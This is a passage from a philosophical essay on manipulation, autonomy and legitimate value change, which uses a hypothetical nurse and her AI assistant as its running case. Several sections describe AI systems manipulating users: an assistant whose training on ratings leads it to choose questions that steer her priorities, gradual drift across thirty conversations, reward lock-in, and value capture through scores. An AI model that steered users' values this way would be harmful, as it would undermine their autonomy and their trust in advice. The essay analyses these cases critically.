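Other accounts treat manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King imagine a doctor who makes clear that they will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that taking it is best, but agrees in order to keep the doctor happy. This account fits nagging and peer pressure well, but it leaves out Iago, who manipulates Othello without pressuring him. Most of its defenders claim only that some manipulation is pressure.

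Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure doesn't explain what the two have in common. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle suggested in 2025 that both work by getting people to make mistakes. On this theory, pressure succeeds when people act against their own better judgement. The nurse may have no such judgement about her career and her mother, so it isn't clear what mistake pressure would lead her to make.

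The simpler pressure account handles this case better. If the assistant turned cold whenever the nurse talked about staying, it would be pressuring her whichever choice was right. But it is hard to decide which downsides count as pressure. If her mother truthfully says she will be lonely, she is telling the nurse about a downside that already exists, whereas threatening never to speak to her again would create a new one. Many real cases lie in between. In *Manipulation*, Sunstein asks about a father who wants his adult child to visit and mentions the years he spent raising them, adding that he may not live much longer. He could be telling the truth and still be using it to pressure his child into visiting.

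### Indifference to reasons

According to Klenk, a manipulator uses a method to get someone to do, think or feel something, without caring whether the method reveals any reasons that person has for it. The manipulator would have used the method even if it had revealed none. Klenk first called this carelessness, but in *Rethinking Manipulation* he switches to "indifference" because manipulators often plan carefully. One of his examples is someone who shares fake news to show that they belong to a group, without caring whether it gives anyone a reason to believe anything.

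The account covers Zaire's advertisers and doesn't require anyone to hide anything. It also suits unsettled values better than most accounts do. The nurse has a reason to stay, because her mother is frail, and a reason to go, because the pay is better, even if there is no fact about which matters more. An adviser can therefore care about showing her those reasons without knowing the right way to rank them.

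But the account also covers parents who get a small child to bed by whatever works. Klenk accepts this, because he uses "manipulation" as a neutral term and thinks it is often permissible with young children. A second problem matters more for the nurse. The definition doesn't seem to cover a recruiter who explains every genuine reason to take the job but never mentions a reason to stay, because that recruiter cares a great deal about revealing reasons for the job. Yet hearing only one side could decide the matter for someone who hasn't ranked her concerns.

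The definitions disagree about the nurse's assistant:

| Influence is manipulative if it… | What someone would need to know | Is the opening question manipulative? |
|---|---|---|
| bypasses deliberation | How the influence works | No, because she thinks about it |
| undermines her response to her reasons | Which responses would be adequate | Unclear, because either ranking might be |
| is hidden | What she knows or could easily find out | Probably, if someone intended the effect |
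| leads her away from the influencer's idea of what is best for her | What the influencer believes | Only if the influencer thinks her career deserves less attention |
| puts pressure on her | Whether anyone imposed a cost | No |
| disregards whether it reveals reasons | How the influencer chose the method | Yes, if an AI can have aims |

Only the definition based on responding adequately to reasons clearly needs a standard of correct attitudes. The trickery definition would need one too if Noggle had chosen an objective standard. The other definitions mostly need facts about the method, the influencer, or what the nurse knows.

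Calling the question manipulative wouldn't settle whether it is illegitimate. Many people would allow an interrogator to manipulate a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. Susser and colleagues think that placing healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria may be manipulative, but that its benefits could justify it. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan suggests that wrongful manipulation violates the terms of a relationship. Her idea seems useful in the nurse's case, because people expect an adviser, unlike a salesperson, not to favour one option. If the company presents its assistant as an adviser, choosing questions for the sake of ratings breaks those terms, whatever the nurse ought to value.

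### Can an AI manipulate without meaning to?

Most of these definitions were written with people in mind and refer to what an influencer intends. Noggle liked that, on his definition, at least the manipulator can always tell whether manipulation is taking place. With an AI, there may be no manipulator who can tell. The encyclopedia describes an algorithm that tries out different versions of a website and keeps whichever makes people stay longest. It could use tactics that would count as manipulation if a person had chosen them.

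People don't always require intent when they judge each other manipulative, so the algorithm's lack of intent may not rule out manipulation. The philosopher Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who don't pay her enough attention. Joan seems to be trying to make them feel guilty, though she doesn't consciously intend to. Marcia Baron thinks it is enough for manipulation that a person wants someone to do something and is reckless about how they get them to do it.

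A definition of manipulation that drops intent altogether can include too much. In *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, Pepp and colleagues describe Daniel, who encounters someone and suddenly feels a strong desire to get drunk and relive the early excitement of a past relationship. That person affected his desires in a way that bypassed his reasoning, but didn't manipulate him. Pepp and colleagues hope to revise the intention-free view so that it includes manipulative algorithms but excludes cases like Daniel's.

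One relevant difference is that the algorithm keeps a tactic because of its effect on people, whereas Daniel's reaction doesn't explain anything the other person did. The encyclopedia makes a similar point about unavoidable influence, using the example of a crowded train. Passengers will inevitably bump into each other, but that doesn't excuse a man who deliberately pushes a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. The nurse's assistant also has to open with some question. Its influence is like an ordinary bump if it picks the question at random, but more like the push if training selected the question because it makes nurses easier to please, even though nothing in the system resembles a wish to harm her.

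Carroll and colleagues say that an AI system intends a behaviour if one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. This definition doesn't require a human-like mind, and they stress that it doesn't excuse the designers. They also describe work by Kenton and colleagues that could help to measure intent by testing whether a system would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. For example, designers could retrain the nurse's assistant in a simulation where the two opening questions have the opposite effects. If it switched questions and nurses still ended up putting their careers first, this would show that its influence wasn't accidental.

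Intent is one of four features that Carroll and colleagues use to describe AI manipulation, along with incentives, covertness and harm. Each causes trouble in a definition:

- **Incentives** aren't enough, because a system may never learn to act on them. They aren't strictly necessary either, because even an untrained system could do something manipulative by chance.
- **Intent** is hard to measure, and researchers don't agree on how to do it. But without it, a harmful action that a system tried once while exploring would count as manipulation.
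- **Covertness** is probably necessary, in their view, but they can't say in general how much a person must fail to understand.
- **Harm** requires a comparison with how the person would otherwise have been, which brings back the problem of choosing a baseline.

Harm is the feature that most clearly depends on a standard of values, but without it, the remaining features can also describe acceptable teaching. A maths tutor that chooses exercises to change what pupils believe has an incentive to influence them and may plan how to do so, and the pupils may not notice. This is acceptable partly because maths has right answers. If the nurse's question has none, designers can't defend an assistant that steers her in this way by comparing it to the tutor.

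*Manipulation, injustice, and technology* separates acting manipulatively from being manipulated. It holds that people's behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the relevant way. Technology can make injustice possible, so people can be manipulated by it even if it has no intentions. This account avoids arguments about machine minds, but it requires a theory of which ways of influencing people are unjust.

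### Armstrong's ten-minute conversation

Most people see nothing wrong with a pleasant ten-minute conversation with someone they disagree with, but they object to brainwashing people into total obedience. Armstrong (2017), in *New circumstances, new values?*, asks what happens if the conversation and the brainwashing are the same thing. No human can rewrite most other people's goals in ten minutes of talking, but he thinks an AI may be able to, and he notes that people have fallen in love in less time. He warns that people's stated preferences, and even their meta-preferences, won't be enough to deal with this, because it is hard to tell how far their approval of conversation depends on what they expect it to do.

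In published experiments, AI has shown far less power than this. The chatbots that Hackenburg and colleagues tested had about this long to persuade people, and changed their opinions only moderately. But the puzzle doesn't depend on what AI can do now. Suppose an AI talks openly, says only true and relevant things, applies no pressure and explains its reasons carefully. Most of the definitions would permit the conversation even if nearly every listener adopted the values the AI had chosen for them.

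One reply is that honest conversation could never be that powerful, so the AI must be using some trick. This is plausible if the AI makes people completely obedient, since few people have good reasons to become that way. It is less convincing for the nurse, who has real reasons on both sides. An AI that knew her well might only have to mention the right ones in the right order.

One could instead accept the result and say that a change brought about honestly is legitimate however quickly it happens. Some sudden changes do seem fine. A person might listen to a ten-minute talk about how pigs live and never eat pork again, and few would say the speaker had wronged them just by being effective.

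Whether a method is acceptable can depend on how strong it is. Drivers may sound their horns, but not horns loud enough to deafen pedestrians. Conversation is probably acceptable partly because listeners can disagree, take time to think or ask someone else. If an AI were so persuasive that these safeguards made no difference, one of the main reasons for allowing conversation would no longer apply, even if the AI used the same words a friend would.

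Strength in this sense means how much the speaker's choice of goal determines the outcome. Designers could measure it with Armstrong's test of changing an AI's goals. Suppose an AI tries to persuade half of a large group of undecided nurses to put their careers first, and the other half to put their mothers first. If 52% of the first half and 48% of the second put their careers first, most of the outcomes depend on the nurses and their circumstances. If the figures are 98% and 2%, the AI's goal determines almost everyone's priorities.

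It is hard to say how large a gap between the two figures is too large, and the answer may depend on how many people the AI talks to. A friend who could shift the odds by four percentage points would rarely change one nurse's decision. An AI with the same gap that advised a million undecided nurses could change the number who put their careers first by 40,000 by changing its goal.

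## Does a value's history decide whether it is a person's own?

Judging an adviser's methods doesn't settle whether the nurse should regard the priorities she ends up with as her own. Philosophers discuss this as a question of autonomy, or self-government. A person governs herself when she acts on her own values, whoever influenced her, but not when she acts on values that other people imposed, even if she is content. Philosophers disagree about what makes a value a person's own, and whether the value's history matters.

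### Endorsing one's own desires

Hierarchical theories, of which Harry Frankfurt's is the best known, rank desires about desires above ordinary ones. As *Desires and Beliefs* (2014) explains Frankfurt's theory, a desire is a person's own if she wants to have it, wants it to lead her to act, and has no deeper aversion to these wants. On this theory, if two addicts crave a drug equally, but one hates the craving and the other is glad of it, only the second addict's craving is his own.

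Gerald Dworkin held a similar theory but added a condition on how the endorsement came about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, his early work denies autonomy to people who identify with their motives only because others have influenced them decisively in certain ways. This condition responds to a serious objection, described in the encyclopedia's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), that manipulation or oppression can taint a person's reflective judgements as much as her everyday decisions. Checking those judgements against higher-order ones leads to the same regress that arises with meta-preferences.

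Alfred Mele's 1995 book *Autonomous Agents* illustrates the objection with the case of Ann, a philosopher who works twelve hours a day and loves it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented, but she has thought carefully about how to live and values many things above philosophy. Their dean wants more publications, so he secretly hires brainwashers, who erase Beth's competing values and give her Ann's. Beth now works as Ann does, enjoys it as much, and wholeheartedly approves of her new life when she reflects on it.

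On Frankfurt's theory, Beth's new values are as much her own as Ann's. He seems to have been willing to accept such results, at least about moral responsibility. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, quotes his view that if someone is wholeheartedly behind a desire, "it really does not matter how he got that way".

Most people who hear about Beth will disagree. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Manipulated Agents* suggests, about a similar case, that a brainwashed person doesn't really identify with her new desires. Using this to defend Frankfurt concedes that history matters, because if Beth has the same thoughts and feelings as Ann, only how she came by her identification could make it less real.

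Another defence is that victims of mind control can't reflect critically on their implanted values. Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, replies that a manipulator can leave that ability intact but make the new values so central that the victim judges everything else by them.

### Would she disown the value if she knew its history?

On a historical theory of autonomy, a value is a person's own only if she acquired it in the right way. John Christman's version lets the person judge her own history. In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, he imagines a revolutionary who is devoted to her cause only because someone kidnapped and tortured her, which she no longer remembers. If she would disavow her devotion on learning this, it isn't autonomous. A person needn't approve of the history itself to be autonomous. A man may think his parents were too strict and still accept the character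 their strictness gave him.

To fail this test, a person must feel alienated from the value, experiencing it as something like an outside force and wanting to reject it, change it and resist its effects. Mild regret isn't enough. The reflection is hypothetical, so a woman who never thinks about her past can still fail. To stop the regress, Christman adds that the reflection must be free of distorting factors that guarantee a particular result, such as drugs, intimidation or an education that left little room for questions.

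Suppose someone tells Beth what the dean did. She may be furious with him, but she can only use her new values to judge whether she wants her old life back, and by those values she was wasting her talent. Weimer argues that this is a problem for Christman's test, because a person's present psychology determines how she responds. If Ann would keep her values even after learning that somebody had implanted them, so would Beth.

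Christman could reply that the brainwashing distorts Beth's reflection, since it guarantees that she will favour her values. But Ann's reflection is equally certain to favour hers, and nobody would call it distorted. The two women differ only in their pasts, so the brainwashing could count as a distortion only because of how it changed Beth, and her hypothetical reaction to that change would no longer decide the case.

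*Autonomous by default* (Quante, 2012) raises a different objection to the alienation test. If only deep alienation counts against a value, people can pass the test despite serious misgivings about how they live. Counting milder forms too would make the test nearly as demanding as the wholehearted endorsement that Christman wanted to avoid.

Reflection can also go wrong without any manipulator. Christman discusses Thomas Hardy's Jude, who is plainly in love with his cousin Sue. When Jude reflects on his feelings in light of his marriage and Christian upbringing, he decides that he feels only a friend's concern for her. The nurse could likewise convince herself of a tidy account of her priorities that leaves out what moves her most.

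### Did it get past her control?

Mele examines the history directly and doesn't rely on the person's verdict about it. In Weimer's summary of the 1995 theory, a value isn't autonomous if both of these things are true:

- The person acquired it in a way that bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life, such as her ability to assess and revise her values.
- Because of this, she is practically unable to get rid of it.

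Beth's new values don't count as her own if the brainwashers made them too firm for her to shed. Ann's values count as her own however firm they are, because she developed them herself. The second condition, that the person can't shed the value, would be too strict by itself. Martin Luther reportedly said that he could do no other, and he may have been unable to give up his convictions, but that doesn't mean they weren't his own.

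Mele's theory allows an exception: a value that bypasses someone's control can still count as hers if she already had attitudes that would support her identifying with it. This could be a problem for unsettled values. Suppose brainwashers fix only whether the nurse's career or her mother comes first. They have bypassed her control and she can't undo the change, but she was already ambitious, which might seem to support putting her career first. The best answer is that her ambition supports wanting the job but not ranking it above her mother, since her love for her mother would support the opposite ranking just as well. On that reading, the brainwashing fails Mele's test even if there is no fact about which ranking was right.

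A good history may not be enough either. Mele describes Alice, an addiction specialist who deliberately makes herself dependent on heroin to study the experience. She later decides the experiment is too dangerous but can't stop wanting the drug. Nothing bypassed her control when she acquired the desire, because she chose to acquire it, but she can no longer control it.

Weimer concludes that to remain autonomous, a person must also be able to recognise when new evidence calls for rethinking a value, and to change the value if she concludes that she should. He would doubt Luther's autonomy if Luther had been unable to take in good evidence that his favourite Bible passages had been inserted by a rebellious translator.

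Mele's later work is about moral responsibility, and it depends much more on what the person was like before. In his clearest example, a woman who has worked hard to become exceptionally kind wakes up with the values of a ruthless killer. Mele argues that she isn't responsible for acting on them, because her long-standing values ruled out even wanting to do such things and manipulators suddenly reversed those values without her consent. This condition doesn't apply to the nurse's unsettled question, because her earlier values didn't rule out either choice.

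### First values and agents without a past

Nobody consents to their first values. Copp (2007), in *Autonomy and the Social Construction of Values*, observes that people might have no values at all without the influence of culture, family and friends, so this influence seems to be a precondition of autonomy. If outside influence stopped a value from being a person's own, nobody would have values of their own.

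Mele can answer that his test forbids only a certain kind of shaping. A baby has hardly any capacity for self-control to bypass, and many people can later revise what they learned as children. But the philosopher Michael McKenna argues that when a child first becomes responsible for anything, the values the child starts with are purely a matter of luck, so their source makes no difference. Mele replies with the example of Mickey, a kind little boy who is given a rascal's values overnight by manipulators. It would seem unfair to blame Mickey for being nasty the next morning. He wasn't yet responsible for his character, but he had learned a little from the consequences of his actions, and he would probably have stayed kind if the manipulators had left him alone.

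An agent with no history at all raises the opposite difficulty. Mele imagines Athena, who comes into existence by magic as an adult with a full set of beliefs and values and the power to drop any of them. He isn't sure such a being is possible, but if she is, he sees nothing to stop her values from being her own from the first moment. A theory that requires a value to have a good history would have to deny this. Mele therefore requires only that a person *lack* a certain kind of bad history, though McKenna argues in *On Manipulated Agents and History-Sensitive Compatibilism* that one could defend a minimal positive requirement instead.

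This choice also matters in ordinary life. When the nurse finally ranks her career against her mother, she has no earlier ranking to build on. If a value had to develop from earlier values in the right way to be a person's own, values constructed like this would be suspect even when nobody had interfered. Under a negative requirement, they are hers unless something went wrong as they formed.

### Sour grapes

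Some of the hardest cases involve no manipulator. Jon Elster's 1983 book *Sour Grapes* takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides he doesn't want them. Preferences that adjust to a person's limited options are called adaptive. Elster objects that this happens without the person's awareness, unlike a deliberate effort to want less. But adapting is often sensible. A footballer who loses a leg and comes to love chess hasn't obviously lost any autonomy.

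A more troubling case is a woman who grows up where only men may enter the professions and who wants only to keep house. On Frankfurt's theory, the wish is her own because she endorses it. If she learned the full history of her upbringing, she might still accept how she turned out. Christman could count her education as a distorting factor if it discouraged questions severely enough, but a gentler education with the same result would pass his test. Mele's test also fits the case badly, because nobody suddenly installed the wish in her.

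In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, Enoch explains why consent matters by appealing to the value of autonomy. If he is right, her consent to an arrangement may carry less weight when the arrangement's injustice produced the preferences that led her to give it.

Relational theories consider a person's standing among other people as well as her psychology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Natalie Stoljar, Paul Benson and Marina Oshana hold that an autonomous person must be free of certain constraints from others when she forms her desires and plans. On this view, the woman's preference is suspect because of men's power over her, whatever she would say on reflection.

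The usual objection is that this builds a political ideal into the concept of autonomy. A woman who freely and thoughtfully joins a strict convent would stop being autonomous because she has placed herself under someone else's authority. Critics worry that only ways of life theorists approve of would then count as autonomous. Defenders answer that a theory without such commitments can't explain why autonomy is worth having, and that reasonable people with different outlooks could accept a modest version.

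AI companions could also produce sour grapes. A lonely man might give up on finding friends and come to prefer talking to a chatbot. He might endorse this preference, know exactly how it arose and have no wish to change it. A relational theorist would still point out that the company that runs the chatbot can change its personality or raise its price at any time, while the man has no say and nobody else to turn to.

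### Thirty small steps

Philosophers designed Beth's case and others like it to test theories about extreme interventions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation calls these interventions "global" manipulation and notes that few people have explored how they relate to everyday manipulation. An AI assistant is more likely to change someone gradually.

Suppose, then, that the nurse starts with a settled view. In January, she rates living near her mother at 80 out of 100. She talks to her assistant once a week, and each conversation lowers the rating by 2 points. After each one, she thinks the change over and approves of it. Thirty weeks later, the rating is 20.

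Suppose also that she would approve of any view within 5 points of the one she holds at the time. She would then approve of every step, even though the whole 60-point change would have appalled her in January.

The new rating is hers on Frankfurt's theory, and would be even if someone had implanted it overnight. It is probably hers on Mele's theory too, because she deliberated at every stage. Mele's later condition about responsibility doesn't apply, since it requires a sudden change.

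Her thirty chances to object make it reasonable to treat slow change more leniently, but they protect her less if the assistant suggested only what it predicted she would accept. Such an assistant arguably did bypass her control, by choosing which thoughts she would deliberate about. Mele's test wasn't designed to decide whether it did. Passing the test also doesn't prove that a value is autonomous, because Mele describes only one way a value can fail to be autonomous.

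The result of Christman's test depends heavily on how her history is described to her. His 2009 version, which Quante reproduces, calls for sustained reflection on an adequately described history. Someone could truthfully tell her that she had thirty thoughtful conversations, and few people would be troubled by that. It may also be true that the company trained the assistant on user ratings, and that nurses who worried less about their families gave higher ones. She might feel quite differently about her new priorities after hearing that. Designers could try this test because an assistant keeps records of its conversations, whereas no one has such a record of a childhood. The test's weakness, as with any approval given afterwards, is that the change she is judging may be the reason she doesn't object to it.

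Under Weimer's upkeep condition, the nurse doesn't have to judge the past. Suppose her mother has a bad fall in September. If the nurse can see that this is a reason to reconsider her priorities, and can act on her conclusion, she still has some control over them. If she explains the fall away, or sees its importance but can't bring herself to care, she has lost that control, even if each conversation was sensible.

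| A value is the person's own if… | Beth's implanted values | The nurse's gradual change | Does the test need an earlier self? |
|---|---|---|---|
| she endorses it wholeheartedly (Frankfurt) | Hers | Hers | No |
| she wouldn't feel alienated on learning its history (Christman) | Perhaps hers, unless her reflection counts as distorted | Depends on her reaction to the full story | No, her present self judges |
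| nobody fixed it in her by bypassing her control (Mele, 1995) | Not hers | Probably hers | It needs her earlier capacities, and sometimes her earlier attitudes |
| she can also reconsider it when she has reason to (Weimer) | Not hers, because of the bypassing | Depends on how she responds to new evidence | The added condition doesn't |
| she formed it free of others' domination (relational theories) | Not hers, given the dean's power | Depends on the company's power and her alternatives | No |

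Tests that don't rely on an earlier self are the relevant ones when values are unsettled, but each brings in some other standard. Christman's uses the attitudes the change has left the nurse with. Weimer's requires a view about what counts as evidence for reconsidering, and relational theories require one about which kinds of power are acceptable. People can argue about these standards in public more easily than about what she truly values, although they will still disagree.

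### What AI researchers have taken from these theories

AI researchers have borrowed more from Frankfurt than from the historical theories. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) uses his account of second-order desires to explain self-authorship, and warns that someone who loses autonomy gives up the ability to decide their own beliefs and values. *The Intercepted Self* applies his idea of identification to future assistants that plan a user's actions from data about past behaviour. Frankfurt's two addicts may behave identically, so an assistant that learned only from their behaviour would help both to get the drug, including the one who wants to stop.

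*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) discusses a proposal that AI should help people reach conclusions they would authentically endorse as their own. It describes a 2023 experiment in which recommending articles based on what people ideally wanted to read lowered engagement, but users felt they had spent their time better. The paper also warns that a model of someone's reflective preferences leaves things out, so an AI that follows the model could undermine the autonomy it was supposed to protect. The result could be a form of reward lock-in. For example, the nurse's AI assistant could steer her back to her January rating after she had changed her mind for good reasons.

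Other work concerns control more than endorsement. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of research on AI and the self, distinguishes feeling free from having real authority over decisions and being able to use it in practice. In one study it covers, teenagers who wrote college application essays with a language model told less personal stories that represented them less well, yet they thought the AI's essays were better. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) examines whether users can revise a direction they set earlier in a conversation. It argues that people don't have control just because they can decide whether to use what an AI produces. Weimer's concern is similar, but it covers a whole life instead of a single conversation.

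*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) defines autonomy as ownership of one's judgements. The only general model it finds for changing people's views while preserving their autonomy is the philosophical inquiry that goes back to Socrates, in which a questioner helps people examine what they think. This would rule out an assistant that changes people's views as a by-product of keeping them engaged.

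## What would an acceptable process of value change look like?

Theories of autonomy mostly provide ways to judge values a person already has. The AI safety researcher Nora Ammann asks what the process of changing values should be like. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023), she argues that human values change, that some of these changes are legitimate and others aren't, and that AI systems increasingly affect which changes occur. She concludes that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones.

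### Three people who come to love jazz

Ammann takes the word "legitimacy" from political philosophy, where it describes how institutions work, so a legitimate parliament can still pass a foolish law. She doesn't judge a value change by its result either, because the change alters the values the person would judge it by.

Her main examples are three people who end up loving jazz. Daniel finds it so dull that he dozes off at a concert with a friend. But he suspects he is missing something, so he spends several weeks listening closely and going to more concerts. He struggles at first but eventually loves jazz as much as his friend does. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological techniques to make its members love it. Finley has no opinion about jazz until a recommender system starts showing them videos about its joys, and within a few weeks they are obsessed.

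Loving jazz is harmless, so the result can't explain why Elsa's case is troubling and Daniel's isn't. According to Ammann, legitimacy depends on how far people determine the process themselves and whether they can still slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel chose to begin and could have quit in any week. Elsa may have chosen to attend her first meetings, but the cult's methods then undermined her ability to steer what was happening to her.

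Ammann concludes that Finley's value change is neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. Finley didn't set out to appreciate jazz, the recommender serves a company's profits, and such platforms can encourage compulsive use. But none of this weakened Finley's control as much as the cult weakened Elsa's.

People can steer a change in their values without having chosen to start it. Many people discover what they love by accident, and one of Ammann's readers points out that people constantly absorb the values of new social groups without deciding to. If a legitimate change had to begin with a deliberate choice, many ordinary changes in values would be illegitimate. Being able to stop or redirect the change seems more important, and it is easier to check. For example, a platform could test whether people who ask for fewer jazz videos get fewer.

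The nurse can close her assistant at any time, which counts in the assistant's favour. But if she doesn't know that its opening question affects her priorities, she has no reason to close it or ask for a different question. Ammann's criterion therefore protects people only from changes they can notice.

### Seeking a value one doesn't have yet

Daniel can't be acting out of love for jazz, because he doesn't love it yet. In *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, Callard (2017) calls this kind of effort to acquire a new value "aspiration". She contrasts it with self-cultivation, in which people change themselves to serve values they already have. For example, she gave up vegetarianism to be a good guest to her relatives in Hungary, who cooked meat for her, and she knew exactly what she would gain. But when she began a doctorate in Classics, she could have said only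 that she wanted a fulfilling life. She wrote Greek prose in the style of Herodotus and learned Italian so she could go to Rome to speak Latin, and she came to see the value of what she was doing only gradually.

This seems to make aspiration irrational. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit argued that when a decision changes someone's core preferences, the person before and the person after have different reasons, so any claim about what the person should choose arbitrarily favours one of them. Callard's answer depends on what she calls proleptic reasons. According to *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), people who act on such a reason know that they don't appreciate some value properly and feel the need to improve. Part of the reason appeals to them now, and part reflects the person they are trying to become. Daniel might go to concerts partly for his friend's company, but he also treats his boredom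 as a sign that he hasn't understood the music yet.

Aspiration also takes time. In *Aspiration*, a review of Callard's book of that name, Thomason explains that people who become parents first imagine parenthood, try to learn about it and watch other people's children, so the decision is only part of a longer transition. A long process gives people more chances to change course, which is what Ammann wants. But length isn't enough by itself, since the nurse's values could change a lot over thirty small steps without the nurse ever aspiring to anything.

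One critic accepts that people try to acquire new values but doubts that explaining this requires a new type of reason. Daniel might simply trust his friend's taste. This dispute matters little for judging influence, because on either view Daniel can sensibly pursue a value he doesn't yet have.

A bigger difficulty is that Callard assumes the change is for the better, and says she can draw her main distinction only for such changes. If so, deciding whether someone is aspiring requires a view about which values are worth acquiring. Elsa, too, might have had an inkling that the cult understood something profound, and worked hard to see it. Aspiration also doesn't quite fit the nurse, who already appreciates both her career and her mother but lacks a ranking of the two.

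Callard is more helpful on how to assist someone whose values are still forming. Aspirants need mentors because they only partly understand what they are after, but they don't want anyone else to take over. Her own best teacher would listen intently and often reply only "Another sentence." Callard would panic and then find that she had more to say. An assistant could prompt the nurse in the same way, although it would still influence her by choosing which of her remarks to pursue.

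### Pills, bridges and contracts

One reader of Ammann's account suggested that a value change might be illegitimate if something physically alters the brain from outside, as heroin does, but then noticed that antidepressants do this too. Perhaps antidepressants are acceptable because people take them voluntarily. But a patient could also voluntarily take a drug that usually helps, or at worst does nothing, and develop schizophrenia from it, so voluntary use may not be enough to make a change legitimate.

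Ammann's criterion deals fairly well with the ordinary patient, who chooses the treatment and can arrange to come off it. It may even favour the drug, since depression can make it hard to direct one's own life. The patient who develops schizophrenia has lost control of the change, so the criterion seems to count it as illegitimate. But if nobody could have predicted the reaction, nobody wronged the patient, so a change can be illegitimate in this sense without anyone having influenced the person illegitimately.

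Another reader compared some changes to crossing a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop halfway. Therapy might be like this if it brings up painful memories and leaves people who quit early worse off. The reader thought such a change could be acceptable even though it was illegitimate, provided the person would endorse it both now and after ideal reflection.

Ammann sees the appeal of this example, but she doubts that ideal reflection leads to a single verdict, or that anyone could know what it would be. She accepts that insisting on legitimacy will sometimes rule out good changes. She would refuse, for example, to press a button that magically made everyone peaceful, unless people had some way to back out. She still prefers to insist on legitimacy because she fears that giving it up would risk much worse outcomes.

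People may not control the crossing even if they know before they step onto the bridge that they won't be able to stop. For example, someone might join Elsa's cult knowing that its methods will make it hard to leave. If consent at the start were always enough, the ability to change course later would add nothing.

The hardest case is an offer of $1 million to take a pill that makes a person 1% more like a mass murderer. Each pill makes the next one easier to accept. People could protect themselves by signing a contract that restricts what their later selves may do, but those selves might object. Under Ammann's criterion, a person should be able to redirect the change, but here the earlier self can keep control only by taking it away from the later one. The contract offers no protection if the later self can cancel it immediately, but if nobody can ever cancel it, it could trap someone who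 has changed their mind for good reasons. A waiting period before cancellation would be a compromise, but the criterion doesn't determine how long it should be.

Ammann calls her self-determination account of legitimacy a starting point and wants to test it on cases from parenting and education. She allows that legitimacy may come in degrees and that some value changes may be neither legitimate nor illegitimate.

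### Preventing people from changing

Ammann thinks an AI that left everyone's values unchanged could still wrong people, even though it would never cause an illegitimate change. She imagines a society that stops its members from taking up pursuits that might lead them to new values. Most people would consider it authoritarian, even if everyone in it stayed content. She adds John Stuart Mill's argument that people have often been wrong about what matters, so they should protect their ability to change their minds.

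One reader objected that people's ultimate values shouldn't change at all, and that Ammann is describing changes in what people want as a means to those values. But the reader admitted that real people confuse means with ends and drift in what they value. An AI that tried to protect only ultimate values would have to work out which ones they were. If the nurse's ranking is still unsettled, the AI might protect a value she hasn't finished forming.

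Reward lock-in is one way for an AI to prevent change, because its objective rewards it for keeping people as they were. Ammann describes another that needs no such reward. She calls it value collapse, a term she takes from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, and it works roughly like this:

1. People's values direct their attention. Someone who values curiosity notices it in others.
2. An explicit measure of a value draws a sharper line around what deserves attention. School grades, for example, draw attention to whatever raises grades.
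3. People then pay less attention to what the measure leaves out, such as wisdom or civic duty, so they are less likely to notice that it leaves anything out. The measure becomes harder to correct.

AI can strengthen this effect by pursuing the measure more thoroughly than people would. A human recruiter might read an unusual application and realise that the firm needs a skill it never thought to list. An AI that ranks applicants against the firm's existing criteria is better at both finding people who meet them and ignoring everyone else. Similarly, an assistant that knew only that Daniel had slept through a jazz concert might have steered him away from the next one, serving his existing preferences but keeping him from discovering a new one.

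*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) warns that AI assistants could cause value collapse by drawing people towards goals that are easy to optimise. It proposes assistants that look after their users' lasting values, but it leaves open how to tell whether such an assistant is giving moral help or subtly manipulating someone.

### Values off the rack

*Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes a closely related problem. Value capture happens when someone's values are rich, subtle or still forming, their surroundings offer an explicit and usually simplified version, and that version comes to dominate their decisions without being adapted to their own life. For example, a relative of Nguyen's went on a long European holiday with two friends who wore Fitbits and refused to go to the opera because it didn't involve enough steps.

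Nguyen's account includes people who never had a settled value to lose. Before a magazine began ranking American law schools, applicants often had to think about what kind of lawyer they wanted to be. Once the rankings existed, most of them aimed for the highest-ranked school they could get into. Something similar could happen to the nurse if her assistant displayed a "life score" based on salary, working hours and commuting time. She might take the job because it raised her score. She would then be relying on the score's weighting of her concerns, which leaves out her mother, instead of deciding for herself how much each one matters.

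Value capture and value collapse often occur together, but they are different. Capture means adopting a ready-made value without adapting it. Collapse, as Nguyen describes it, happens when people stop exploring because their very explicit values make it easy to dismiss anything new.

Nguyen stresses that the values people acquire through value capture may not suit them. This can happen without force or deception, since people often buy a Fitbit hoping that it will change what motivates them. He is undecided about whether capture violates autonomy. He was miserable when he judged his rock climbing by the standard difficulty scale, and enjoyed himself when he started looking for elegant climbs instead. People can learn from boredom, dread and interest whether a value suits them, but only if they are willing to adjust it. A friend taught Nguyen to appreciate jazz, and he suspects she would have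 been disappointed if, ten years later, he still valued exactly what she did.

This test and Ammann's can give different results. Someone who freely buys a Fitbit and could take it off at any moment keeps control of the process, but they may still be captured if they never think of taking it off. Nguyen doesn't think capture is always wrong, since a ready-made value saves effort and helps with motivation. He also doesn't count it as capture if people use step counts for a few months, ask whether they feel any better, and are prepared to stop counting.

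His test has a weakness when the system that supplies a value also affects how pleasant that value is to live by. If a chatbot made the nurse's evenings delightful whenever she talked about work, she would get real, positive feedback about putting her career first, but that feedback would mostly reflect the chatbot's behavior.

### One system and millions of people

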